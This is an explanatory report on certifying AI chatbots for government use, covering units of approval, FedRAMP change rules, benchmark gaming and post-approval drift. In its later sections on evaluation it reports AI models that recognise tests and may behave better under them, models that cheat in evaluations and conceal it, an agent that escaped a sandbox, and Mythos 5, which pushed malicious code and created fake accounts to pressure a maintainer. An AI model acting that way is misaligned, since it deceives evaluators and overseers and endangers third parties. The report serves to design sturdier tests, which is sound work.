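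Ranbaxy formally left by choice, like supplier I in the invented list, but it did so because the evidence for its products had been discredited. Counting only expulsions as removals would miss this case, while counting every exit would put Ranbaxy in the same category as Element AI. Whoever keeps the list has to record the reason for each exit when it happens, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it from a list of names years later.

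The 2004 removals are also relevant to what a re-examination should cover. WHO removed the pills because of faults in the tests that had qualified them for the list, not because it had found the pills themselves to be bad. Inspectors discovered the faults by visiting the laboratories and checking the original data.

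## Deciding what the certificate covers

In the invented list, supplier A was selling version 4 of its product under an approval based on a check of version 1. Whether A has broken a rule depends on the unit of approval, which is what the certificate covers. If the list approves suppliers, A has done nothing wrong, since it is still the same firm, but if the list approves versions, A has been selling an unapproved product since version 2 came out.

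Choosing what to certify is harder for chatbots than for most software, because a chatbot's answers depend on several layers that different people control. A developer trains the model, someone writes the system prompt, and someone else may connect the model to tools such as a calculator or to a store of documents that it searches before answering (retrieval). The AI evaluation research group TAIRC points out in *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* that a reseller may also add content filters, so the model named in a bid may not be the system that employees use.

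| Unit of approval | What can change without a new check | Work for whoever runs the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anything about any of its products | One check of each firm's record |
| Cloud service | The model, its prompt and its filters, if data still flows the same way | A security assessment, then reading change notices |
| Model family | Prompts, tools and documents; possibly new models in the family | One round of tests per family, plus disputes over what belongs to it |
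| Model version | Prompts, tools, documents and outside filters | One round of tests per release |
| Configured system in a stated use | The world around it, such as benefit rules or the kind of people asking | One round of tests per system, and another whenever a part changes |

Units lower in the table take much more work to approve. For example, a list might have ten suppliers, each with two model families, and each family might get four new releases a year. Twenty-five agencies might use the list, each running four AI systems. Approving suppliers would then take ten checks and approving families would take 20, and the results might stand for years. Approving versions would take 80 rounds of tests a year. Approving systems would take 1,000 rounds a year if each of the 100 systems received four new model releases and its agency also changed a prompt, tool or document source six times.

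### What counts as a family

GSA has chosen the middle row. Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, said in August 2025 that it approves "model families based on their passing of these evaluation sets", according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. GSA planned to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together, and a safety board would then consider whether the family's behaviour met GSA's standards. Whitman stressed that GSA was only measuring Grok at that stage and had not put it into operation.

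A family certificate spreads the cost of one round of tests over several products, but "family" has no fixed meaning. It can refer to successive generations, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4, or to models released together for different kinds of work, such as Sol, Terra and Luna in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. A certificate for models released together covers products that exist on the day of the test, while one for successive generations might extend to models that nobody has built yet. Whitman did not say whether the approval of earlier Grok models would cover a Grok 5. The simplest remedy is to name every member on the certificate and treat any later model as new. The testers should also test each member, since a good result for the largest model is weak evidence about the smallest.

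GSA's plan for Grok had another feature worth copying. Its testers would run the model with no system prompt, then with an ordinary one, and then with a hostile one. The second run is closer than the first to what an employee would see, and comparing it with the third gives some idea of how far a bad instruction could change the model's behavior. If the difference is large, a certificate that ignores the system prompt is of little use.

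### How Grok changed and kept its name

Whitman was speaking a month after Grok produced antisemitic output, the clearest public case of a prompt overturning a chatbot's behaviour. A language model generates each reply from all the text in its context, which includes the system prompt in every conversation, so a new line in that prompt can affect every answer at once.

Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as PolitiFact recounts. On July 8 the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

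xAI's own account of the cause is more complicated than that one added line. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that a code update late on July 7 had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time, and traced the behaviour to three lines. These instructed Grok to be blunt and not fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". Together they led Grok to echo whatever earlier posts in a thread contained, including hate speech.

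xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. A company has an obvious interest in an explanation that clears its main product. But the *New York Times* later found independent evidence that prompts alone could move Grok's answers a long way, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its developer interface, each time supplying a system prompt that xAI had used on a different date. With the prompt from May 16, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from July 6, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to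 the right on more than half of the questions.

The three lines that xAI blamed also show a limit of GSA's hostile prompt. Two of them look harmless, and a reviewer might well have approved an instruction to be engaging. The lines caused the failure in combination with extremist posts that Grok was reading on X. A tester who writes an openly hostile prompt and gives the model polite questions could miss this failure. The test has to combine the real prompt with the kind of material the system will encounter in use.

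xAI changed Grok repeatedly that month. After the weekend edit and the faulty update, it removed the old instructions, replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, issued a new prompt on July 11 and restored an earlier one on July 15. A certificate for the supplier, or for the whole Grok family, would have remained valid through all of this. A certificate for the version would have lapsed on July 9, the day after the worst posts. Only a certificate that named the prompt would have lapsed at the first edit.

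An agency might not have received the same answers, because xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without the instructions it used on X, and the *Times* found that version much more neutral on the same questions. So the July episode is poor evidence for rejecting the business product, and a good result for that product would have been poor evidence for approving the chatbot on X. GSA's later dispute over whether to suspend Grok was partly about other matters, but a list that says only "Grok" doesn't distinguish the business product from the chatbot on X.

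### A new model inside an approved service

A cloud service certificate allows an even bigger change, replacing the model itself. In April 2026, FedRAMP certified ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's developer platform at its Moderate level, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. The strongest model available to agencies was then GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, and federal customers had it one day later. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* reported in August that the new models had been added under the existing certification and that several were available to all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services.

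The rules allowed this because FedRAMP certifies the service. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) tells providers to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or to affect whether outsiders can read it, tamper with it or cut off access to it. Little of this has to change if GPT-5.6 runs behind the same access controls as GPT-5.5, even if the new model gives agencies different advice on every question.

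FedRAMP's change rules follow the same logic. Its *Significant Change Notification* (2026) gives adding a model to an approved AI service as an example of an "adaptive" change, provided the addition doesn't expose federal data to new services. The provider has to notify its customers within ten business days of finishing the change, so an agency could have received GPT-5.6 on July 10 and the notice on July 24. An AI feature that handles federal data in a new way, such as by training on it, counts as "transformative" and requires 30 business days' advance notice.

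The rules don't mention system prompts. A provider could plausibly class a prompt edit as one of the normal fixes and improvements that FedRAMP calls "routine recurring", and the rules discourage formal notices for those. An edit like the one xAI made to Grok might then reach every agency without any notice.

FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* sets out the old procedure, under which a provider needed an agency's approval to add a model. The provider met the agency, wrote a change request with a security impact analysis, and engaged an assessor, who drew up a test plan. Once the agency approved the request and the plan, the provider made the change, and the assessor tested it and wrote a report. The agency then decided whether to accept the result. FedRAMP called this a "devastating bottleneck", which was one reason it loosened the procedure. Certifying every model version would probably cause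 similar delays, which carry their own risks if they keep agencies on an old model with known faults.

In 2024 FedRAMP also planned to use set benchmarks of what models could do to choose which generative AI services to review first. GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) explains that FedRAMP switched to model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations, after feedback from customers. A model card can help a buyer choose, but reading one doesn't test what the model can do.

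Other officials examined GPT-5.6 in a review separate from FedRAMP's. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 as the first US frontier model cleared for release through a government access process. An agency can't assume that this review covered questions such as whether the model explains disability benefits correctly.

Nextgov/FCW also reported that a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after a breach from a testing environment. A certificate of a service's security does not cover this kind of conduct, which a certificate of a model's behaviour would have to address. The attack did not come from ChatGPT Enterprise, the certified service, so it is not evidence that the service was insecure.

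Certifying a version only works if the supplier keeps that version on sale. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* states that the government interface offers the latest model family and snapshots (fixed copies of a model) as they come out, but no legacy models. An agency that spent two months testing its system on one model may have to move to the next before it has finished using the results. TAIRC notes that White House budget office guidance encourages agencies to roll back when a new version performs badly, which is difficult if the supplier has withdrawn the old one. Versions can be fixed in other parts of the product, since OpenAI tells agency programmers to use one exact version of its command-line tool.

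### Why the route belongs on the certificate

People can reach the same model through its developer's website, an API or another company's cloud, and each route can have different instructions, tools and safeguards. Whitman told FedScoop that GSA gets its commercial models through the Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds, and that it could study Grok 3 once the model became available on Microsoft's. Results from tests on Microsoft's cloud would apply to Grok on X only if the testers recreated the instructions xAI used on X.

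A dispute over election information shows how differences between a model's interfaces can undermine a test. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported on a nonprofit's test of chatbots' election answers that autumn. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive on its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface.

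If the nonprofit is right, the route does not explain Claude's errors. Anthropic's objection was still reasonable to raise, because nobody could have ruled it out without testing both routes. It also raises a problem for government buyers, who often build their own services on developer interfaces. If safeguards are inactive there, the results from the developer interface are the ones that matter to them.

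According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, in 2024 Meta dismissed a test of its Llama 2 model conducted through a developer interface as "meaningless", and the testers replied that companies build their apps on such interfaces. Llama 2's answers included the false claim that Californians could vote by text message. In its election work that year, Anthropic described different protections for different ways of reaching its models, including changes to the prompt on its own website and audits of how customers used its developer interface.

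The ordinary and government versions of a model may also differ in how they search the web. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reported that two Claude models used web search for 92% and 95% of more than 600 test prompts about the US midterms. If an agency switches search off, the models will answer without that help. The FedRAMP version of ChatGPT searches OpenAI's stored copies of web pages rather than the live web, so its results may be older. A tester could see the ordinary version correctly report yesterday's change to a benefit rate, then certify a government version that still gives the old rate.

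The certificate should therefore name the route, and the testers should use that route. If a supplier wants approval for two routes, the testers can run the full set of cases on one and a sample on the other, and extend the sample if the results differ.

### A certificate for a benefits-advice assistant

TAIRC argues that a certificate should cover the narrowest unit, a model within a particular system that performs a defined public function under enforceable contract terms. That is the right unit where a wrong answer can deprive someone of money or rights, but 1,000 rounds of tests a year would be a poor use of public money if most of them were for memo-drafting tools.

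A scheme can divide the work between a central team and the agencies. In the invented example, the central team tests the 80 releases a year, and the agencies certify only the ten systems out of 100 that could do serious harm. If each of those ten changes ten times a year, the total is 180 rounds of testing. The agencies still have to test each system as a whole, because a sound model can give bad advice when it retrieves the wrong document, but they can skip the general questions that the central team has already answered.

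To choose the ten, federal agencies can start with the "high-impact" uses for which budget office rules already require testing before deployment. In these uses, an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious legal or safety consequences. An agency would be wise to also include an assistant that only explains benefits. It might fall outside the definition because it makes no decisions, but a claimant wrongly told that she is ineligible may never apply.

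The certificate below is for an invented assistant on the website of an invented state benefits department.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Supplier's model 4.2, snapshot of September 15, 2026, with automatic upgrades off |
| Access route | Supplier's government developer interface, through the department's website |
| System prompt | Department's prompt, revision 12, with a digital fingerprint of the text; supplier's declaration of any instructions it adds |
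| Tools | Document search and the department's benefit calculator, revision 3; no web search, email or access to case files |
| Retrieval sources | The department's rulebook and its public guidance pages |
| Languages | English and Spanish, with separate test results for each |
| Permitted use | Explaining to the public who can claim food and housing benefits and how to apply, with a link to the rule and a caseworker's phone number |
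| Excluded use | Deciding, ranking or investigating claims; advice on appeals, immigration or tax |
| Tested and expires | Tested November 16–27, 2026; expires November 30, 2027, or when the supplier withdraws the snapshot, if sooner |
| Invalidating changes | Any change to the model, route, prompt, tools or filters; a new document source, language or use |

The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the prompt, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor can use it to confirm in seconds that the department is still using revision 12. It can't detect a change in the supplier's own hidden instructions, so the certificate also needs the supplier's declaration. If the supplier doesn't honor that declaration, only repeated tests of the live system are likely to reveal the breach.

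The department may update its guidance pages without losing the certificate. This lets some untested text into the system, but making the assistant wait for a retest would be worse, because it would keep quoting last year's income limits. This permission does not cover adding a new source. A collection of advice from outside charities, for example, might contradict the rulebook, and the testers would never have seen how the assistant handles the conflict.

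Each language gets a separate result because an average could hide a failure. If testers ask 900 questions in English and 100 in Spanish, and the assistant gets 95% of the English questions right but only 60% of the Spanish ones, its overall score is 91.5%. A department with an overall pass mark of 90% would approve the assistant even though it gets two in five Spanish questions wrong.

Staff may find the rule on prompts too strict, because even correcting a spelling mistake would void the certificate. They can save up minor edits and have them tested together. If a fault is already harming claimants, the department could borrow FedRAMP's emergency rule, which lets a provider make the change first and complete the notices and the assessment afterwards.

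## Testing so that a pass is hard to game

The certificate for the invented benefits assistant names a model version, an access route and a prompt, so an auditor can check that the department still uses the system that passed. The auditor also needs grounds for believing the score. Suppliers have a strong incentive to raise their results, and that is often easier than improving the product. They can do it by five main routes:

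- Training on test items. The developer trains the model on the test questions or close copies of them, so the model can repeat answers that it couldn't have worked out. This can happen by accident if a published test ends up among the web pages that the developer collects for training.
- Submitting many variants and keeping the best. The supplier enters several versions, or one version several times, and reports only the highest score.
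- Tuning a special configuration. The supplier enters the model with a prompt, tools or settings that ordinary customers don't get.
- Optimizing for a published threshold. The supplier works on whatever lifts the score over the pass mark and neglects what the test doesn't count.
- Behaving differently under test. The model picks up signs of a test and acts more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

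A supplier can take most of these routes without lying, and may take the first or the last without knowing it, so a promise to be honest is not enough.

The threshold route is the hardest to close because suppliers and buyers both have a legitimate interest in knowing the standard. Suppose a scheme passes any chatbot that gives hateful replies to no more than 1% of test prompts. A supplier could meet that limit by making its chatbot refuse every question that mentions religion, including a clerk's question about religious exemptions from a school rule. Testers can counter this by scoring needless refusals in the same test and setting minimum scores for each language and topic as well as overall. Tillipman's proposal to publish the standard while keeping the questions secret leaves the route partly open, but buyers need to know the standard to interpret a pass.

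A published pass mark also gives suppliers little reason to improve a product that already scores slightly above it. Many products may then score close to the mark, where luck most affects whether they pass.

### Ten attempts at the same standard

Suppose an assistant answers 88% of benefits questions correctly in the long run, and the scheme requires 90%. The testers ask it 500 fresh questions, so the pass mark is 450. On average the assistant will get 440 right, but by chance it will do better on some sets of questions than on others.

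The chance of exactly k correct answers is C(500, k) × 0.88^k × 0.12^(500 − k), where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 500. Summing this for k from 450 to 500 gives 0.0932, so the substandard assistant has a 9.3% chance of passing.

Now suppose the supplier may try ten times, with fresh questions each time, without improving the assistant or seeing the questions in advance. The chance of failing all ten is 0.9068^10, or about 0.376, so the chance of passing at least once is 62.4%.

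The table compares some rules the scheme could adopt. The last column is for a better assistant that answers 92% of questions correctly. It is included because a rule that keeps out bad products is of little use if it also keeps out good ones.

| Rule | Chance that the 88% assistant passes | Chance that the 92% assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 9.3% | 95% |
| Two attempts, best one counts | 18% | 99.8% |
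| Ten attempts, best one counts | 62% | Over 99.9% |
| Ten attempts, but each pass needs a second pass on 500 new questions | 8.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Ten attempts pooled, with 4,500 correct out of 5,000 needed | 0.0005% | Over 99.9% |

A limit of two attempts is easy to enforce and barely disadvantages a good supplier. Pooling results across attempts is far more effective at preventing lucky passes, but it can count old failures against a supplier that has fixed a real fault. If a product averages 80% over four attempts and scores 93% after a repair, its pooled score is below 83%. The scheme could pool only results from the same version, though a supplier might then make a trivial change and call the result a new version. For suppliers that retake the test after failing, requiring a second pass on new questions is a reasonable compromise.

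A product that is right exactly 90% of the time meets the standard, but it has a 54% chance of passing on a single attempt. A second attempt raises that to 79%, which is a good reason to allow one. A longer test would not help this product, because a product at exactly 90% passes about half the time however many questions the test has. Longer tests help distinguish products slightly above the standard from those slightly below it.

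The arithmetic assumes the questions are independent. If 50 of the 500 are versions of one question about rent, the assistant will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, which makes lucky passes more common.

A supplier may still compare as many versions as it likes in private, using its own questions, and enter the best one, as in ordinary product development. The official score stays fair because the supplier didn't use it to choose the version.

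### How private variants distorted a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into ratings. Developers advertise a high place on it much as they would a credential, although it certifies nothing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

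They found that the site had let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found none from academic laboratories, which may not have known that private testing was possible.

To find out how much a second attempt helps, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their models under different names. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers then entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had looked strong in internal tests. Those were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

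The margin of error for each identical copy was about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is no larger than chance would produce. A developer that can hide the lower rating still gains those points without improving its model. The study's simulations are less reliable on how fast this advantage grows, because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and another reports about 50 points from 20.

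In the same study, researchers trained versions of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, while performance on other tasks improved little. A developer can therefore raise a model's score a lot by training it on similar questions, even if the test questions are kept secret.

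Singh and colleagues also point out that a model on the leaderboard was not necessarily the one the public could use. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the Arena rating of an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model it released.

Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena, and they disclosed that they had entered several of its models. Their complaint that the site favoured larger rivals therefore deserves some caution, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on that complaint. They recommend that the site permanently publish every score and cap private variants, for example at three per provider at a time. A government list could adopt both rules. Small suppliers might hesitate to enter if every failure became public, so the list-keeper could show failed attempts only to buyers.

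### One model with two scores

A difference in setup can move a score just as far without any concealment. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. This is not cheating, because ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, openly reports both kinds of result.

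The two setups use different harnesses, the software around a model that feeds it information and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the difference for an earlier model, whose score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

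OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had argued for such a change. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without supplier-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are sensible, because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model works with the features its developer built for it.

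Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other can be misleading. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. A buyer comparing Gemini's adapted score with Claude's standard one would think Gemini was well ahead, although Claude beat it by more than 30 points under equal conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% figure alone.

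A model's score depends on its settings, even within one harness. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability. If a supplier takes the entry test at maximum effort and an agency then runs the model on a faster setting, the agency may get a much weaker product than the one that passed.

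For a government list, the fair setup to test is the one agencies will use. If a supplier sells the adapter to every customer, testing without it would understate the product's performance. The supplier could choose any configuration it offers for sale, as long as the certificate records the harness and effort setting and the approval covers only that configuration.

### The cars that recognised their test

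Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a certified product that could detect when it was being tested. A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency to sell a model in the United States. The main test took place in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew.

Volkswagen's software monitored signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched test conditions, the software ran the emission controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars worldwide with this kind of software.

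Road tests led to the discovery. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published results for three diesel cars they had tested on the road with portable instruments for the International Council on Clean Transportation. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in a laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulators still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators had refused to certify its diesels for the next model year.

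Running the laboratory test more often would only have produced more false passes. The researchers compared the car's laboratory and road results, which didn't require reading its software. A list-keeper can likewise compare a chatbot's test results with its results in ordinary use, even if nobody fully understands its inner workings.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the detection rule on purpose, but a language model may respond to signs of a test without being programmed to. Its training data includes many descriptions of AI tests, and parts of its training resemble them. A supplier could therefore truthfully declare that it added no test-detecting feature, even if its model behaves better under test than in ordinary use.

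### When a model recognises a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. The study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, which does not establish that they would act differently as a result.

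Agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, can find more clues than a chatbot. In April 2026 AISI reported on running an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

More realistic tests can make a pass harder to game. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment. This result is encouraging, but it applies to the models available that spring, so testers have to check it again for each new model.

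The incident that AISI investigated in October 2026 shows what can happen when a model wrongly concludes that its surroundings are fake. In July, AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

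Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and they recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. A supplier should not be able to get a failure dismissed by arguing that the model thought nobody would get hurt.

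Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains it. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, and if the models behaved better because they recognised the test, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

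Much of a benefits assistant's entry test is less exposed to this problem. A model that doesn't know the income limit for food aid can't produce it by recognising a test, although it might answer more carefully. Recognition matters most in tests of conduct, such as whether an agent respects the limits on what it may do. Testers with a small budget should save their most realistic scenarios for those tests.

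### Keeping the questions secret

The usual defence against training on test items is to withhold them from developers. NIST launched a platform for this, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026 (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations contribute unpublished data and a task to perform on it, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests as a neutral host. It plans to publish the scores on a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty.

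The platform began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST plans to accept only a few more in the first phase, though it hopes to have hundreds eventually. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first three tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A good result on any of them would reveal little about whether a chatbot can explain housing benefit. But the arrangement could suit a government list well, because a benefits department could contribute past questions and answers its caseworkers had checked.

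Test questions are also hard to keep secret once testing starts. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question the testers send. Singh and colleagues explain that developers who served models on Chatbot Arena through their own interfaces could collect all the prompts sent to those models. A scheme can run the model in a cloud account that the testers control, or forbid the developer by contract to keep the questions. The safest course is to retire each question after one use.

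If an expert needs an hour to write and check each question, ten attempts with 500 new questions each take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. This is another reason to limit attempts. The scheme should also publish retired questions, because outsiders otherwise can't judge the quality of the secret ones.

### Testing the product that agencies buy

Anonymous testing is the closest equivalent to the road tests that caught Volkswagen. Testers use an ordinary agency account and mix their questions in with real work, at an ordinary pace. The supplier can't prepare a special configuration for them because it doesn't know who they are.

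Government versions of chatbots are generally open only to identified customers, so the testers would have to borrow an account from a cooperating agency, and the contract would have to allow it. The questions also have to look real, because the supplier, and perhaps the model, can easily detect an account that sends 500 neatly worded questions in an hour. Testers can do better by using questions that staff or claimants have asked, with personal details removed.

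This method is safest for systems that only answer questions. Testing a live agent that can send email or spend money could hurt outsiders, as the Mythos incident nearly did. Testers should run such an agent in a closed copy of its working environment and accept that it may recognise that it is in a copy.

### Logging every attempt

The limits in the table only work if someone counts the attempts. The supplier should have to register each attempt in a log before starting it, and the log should record the version, settings, question set and result. An abandoned attempt has to count as a failure, or a supplier that sees poor early results could withdraw and start again. The log should count attempts by underlying model, because two resellers might enter the same model under different names. The list-keeper should hold the log, because an assessor paid by the supplier may prefer not to record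 a failure.

The testers should keep full transcripts too, because a model can inflate its score without its supplier's help. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts in hacking exercises. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the testing software for the answer. GPT-5.4 attempted such shortcuts in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An assistant with web search could similarly look up the answers to an entry test if anyone had posted them online.

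Asking a model about its cheating afterwards doesn't work well. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating across many runs, but warns that the monitor may miss cases. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. On a 500-question test, an assessor could read every answer the monitor flags and a random 50 of the others in a day or two.

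### Comparing the test with real use

The last check is to grade a sample of the system's real answers by the same rules as the test. Suppose the benefits assistant got 450 of 500 answers right in the test (90%), but caseworkers find that only 425 of 500 real answers are correct (85%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about one to nine percentage points, so the drop is probably real but could be small.

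The gap might have an innocent explanation, because claimants may ask harder questions than the testers did. The testers can check by running the same 500 real questions through the original test setup. If the assistant again gets about 85% right, the entry test was too easy and the scheme should replace it. If it gets 90%, the assistant does better under test than in ordinary use, and the supplier should have to explain why. Rerunning a fixed set of secret questions at intervals can later show whether the live system is changing.

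The graders must not know which answers came from the test, and they need enough expertise to recognise a wrong answer that sounds right. On a platform such as USAi, where GSA has chosen not to see other agencies' data, those agencies would have to grade the answers themselves and report the results.

This comparison also comes too late to protect the first users. A scheme can reduce the harm by letting two or three agencies use a newly certified system provisionally, and opening it to the rest once those first agencies have graded its first few hundred real answers.

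## Detecting changes after approval

The benefits assistant's certificate runs for a year, and in that time the assistant can get worse in four ways. Each leaves a different trace:

- The supplier changes the model or its settings. It might edit its hidden instructions, or cut the time the model spends reasoning to save money. The department can detect this with a sentinel test set, a fixed, secret set of cases that it reruns on the live system at intervals. The questions stay the same, so worse answers mean that something in the system has changed.
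- The users or cases change. A factory closes, say, and thousands of people who have never claimed anything start asking how severance pay affects food benefits. Sentinel results stay flat because the system is the same. The department will see a change in the mix of incoming questions, and perhaps more errors when it checks a sample of real answers.
- The facts or rules change. The legislature raises an income limit and the assistant keeps quoting the old one. Sentinel results may look perfect, because the answer key is out of date too. Caseworkers will find the errors if they check recent answers against the current rules.
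- Staff put the tool to new uses. A caseworker might start asking the assistant whether to refuse a claim, which the certificate excludes. The error rate may not move at all, but the usage logs will contain questions outside the permitted use.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 sources on how to watch for such problems. It uses "data drift" for a change in the cases and "concept drift" for a change in the relationship between a case and its correct answer. Neither term covers a supplier replacing the model overnight, which is a serious omission for chatbots because the supplier usually runs the model on its own servers.

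### Changes behind a stable model name

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that these versions were openly different, but researchers still cite the 2023 study as evidence that models change silently.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which ten companies serve models to programmers, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three were on open-weight models, which anyone can download and host.

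The researchers found no changes at OpenAI, which is encouraging for an agency that uses one of its dated snapshots. But they watched OpenAI's 19 endpoints for a combined total of only 6.9 years, and a rate of 0.4 changes a year could have produced none in that time. The method also can't distinguish a harmless change of hardware from a new model. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

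A later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.

Other studies have measured changes in how models behave. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long simulated conversations with ChatGPT-5 about conspiracies and delusions. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between August and October 2025, although they used the same model name in the developer interface both times. That name ends in "latest", so OpenAI never promised that it would always refer to the same model. An agency that put such a name on a certificate would not have identified a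 specific model.

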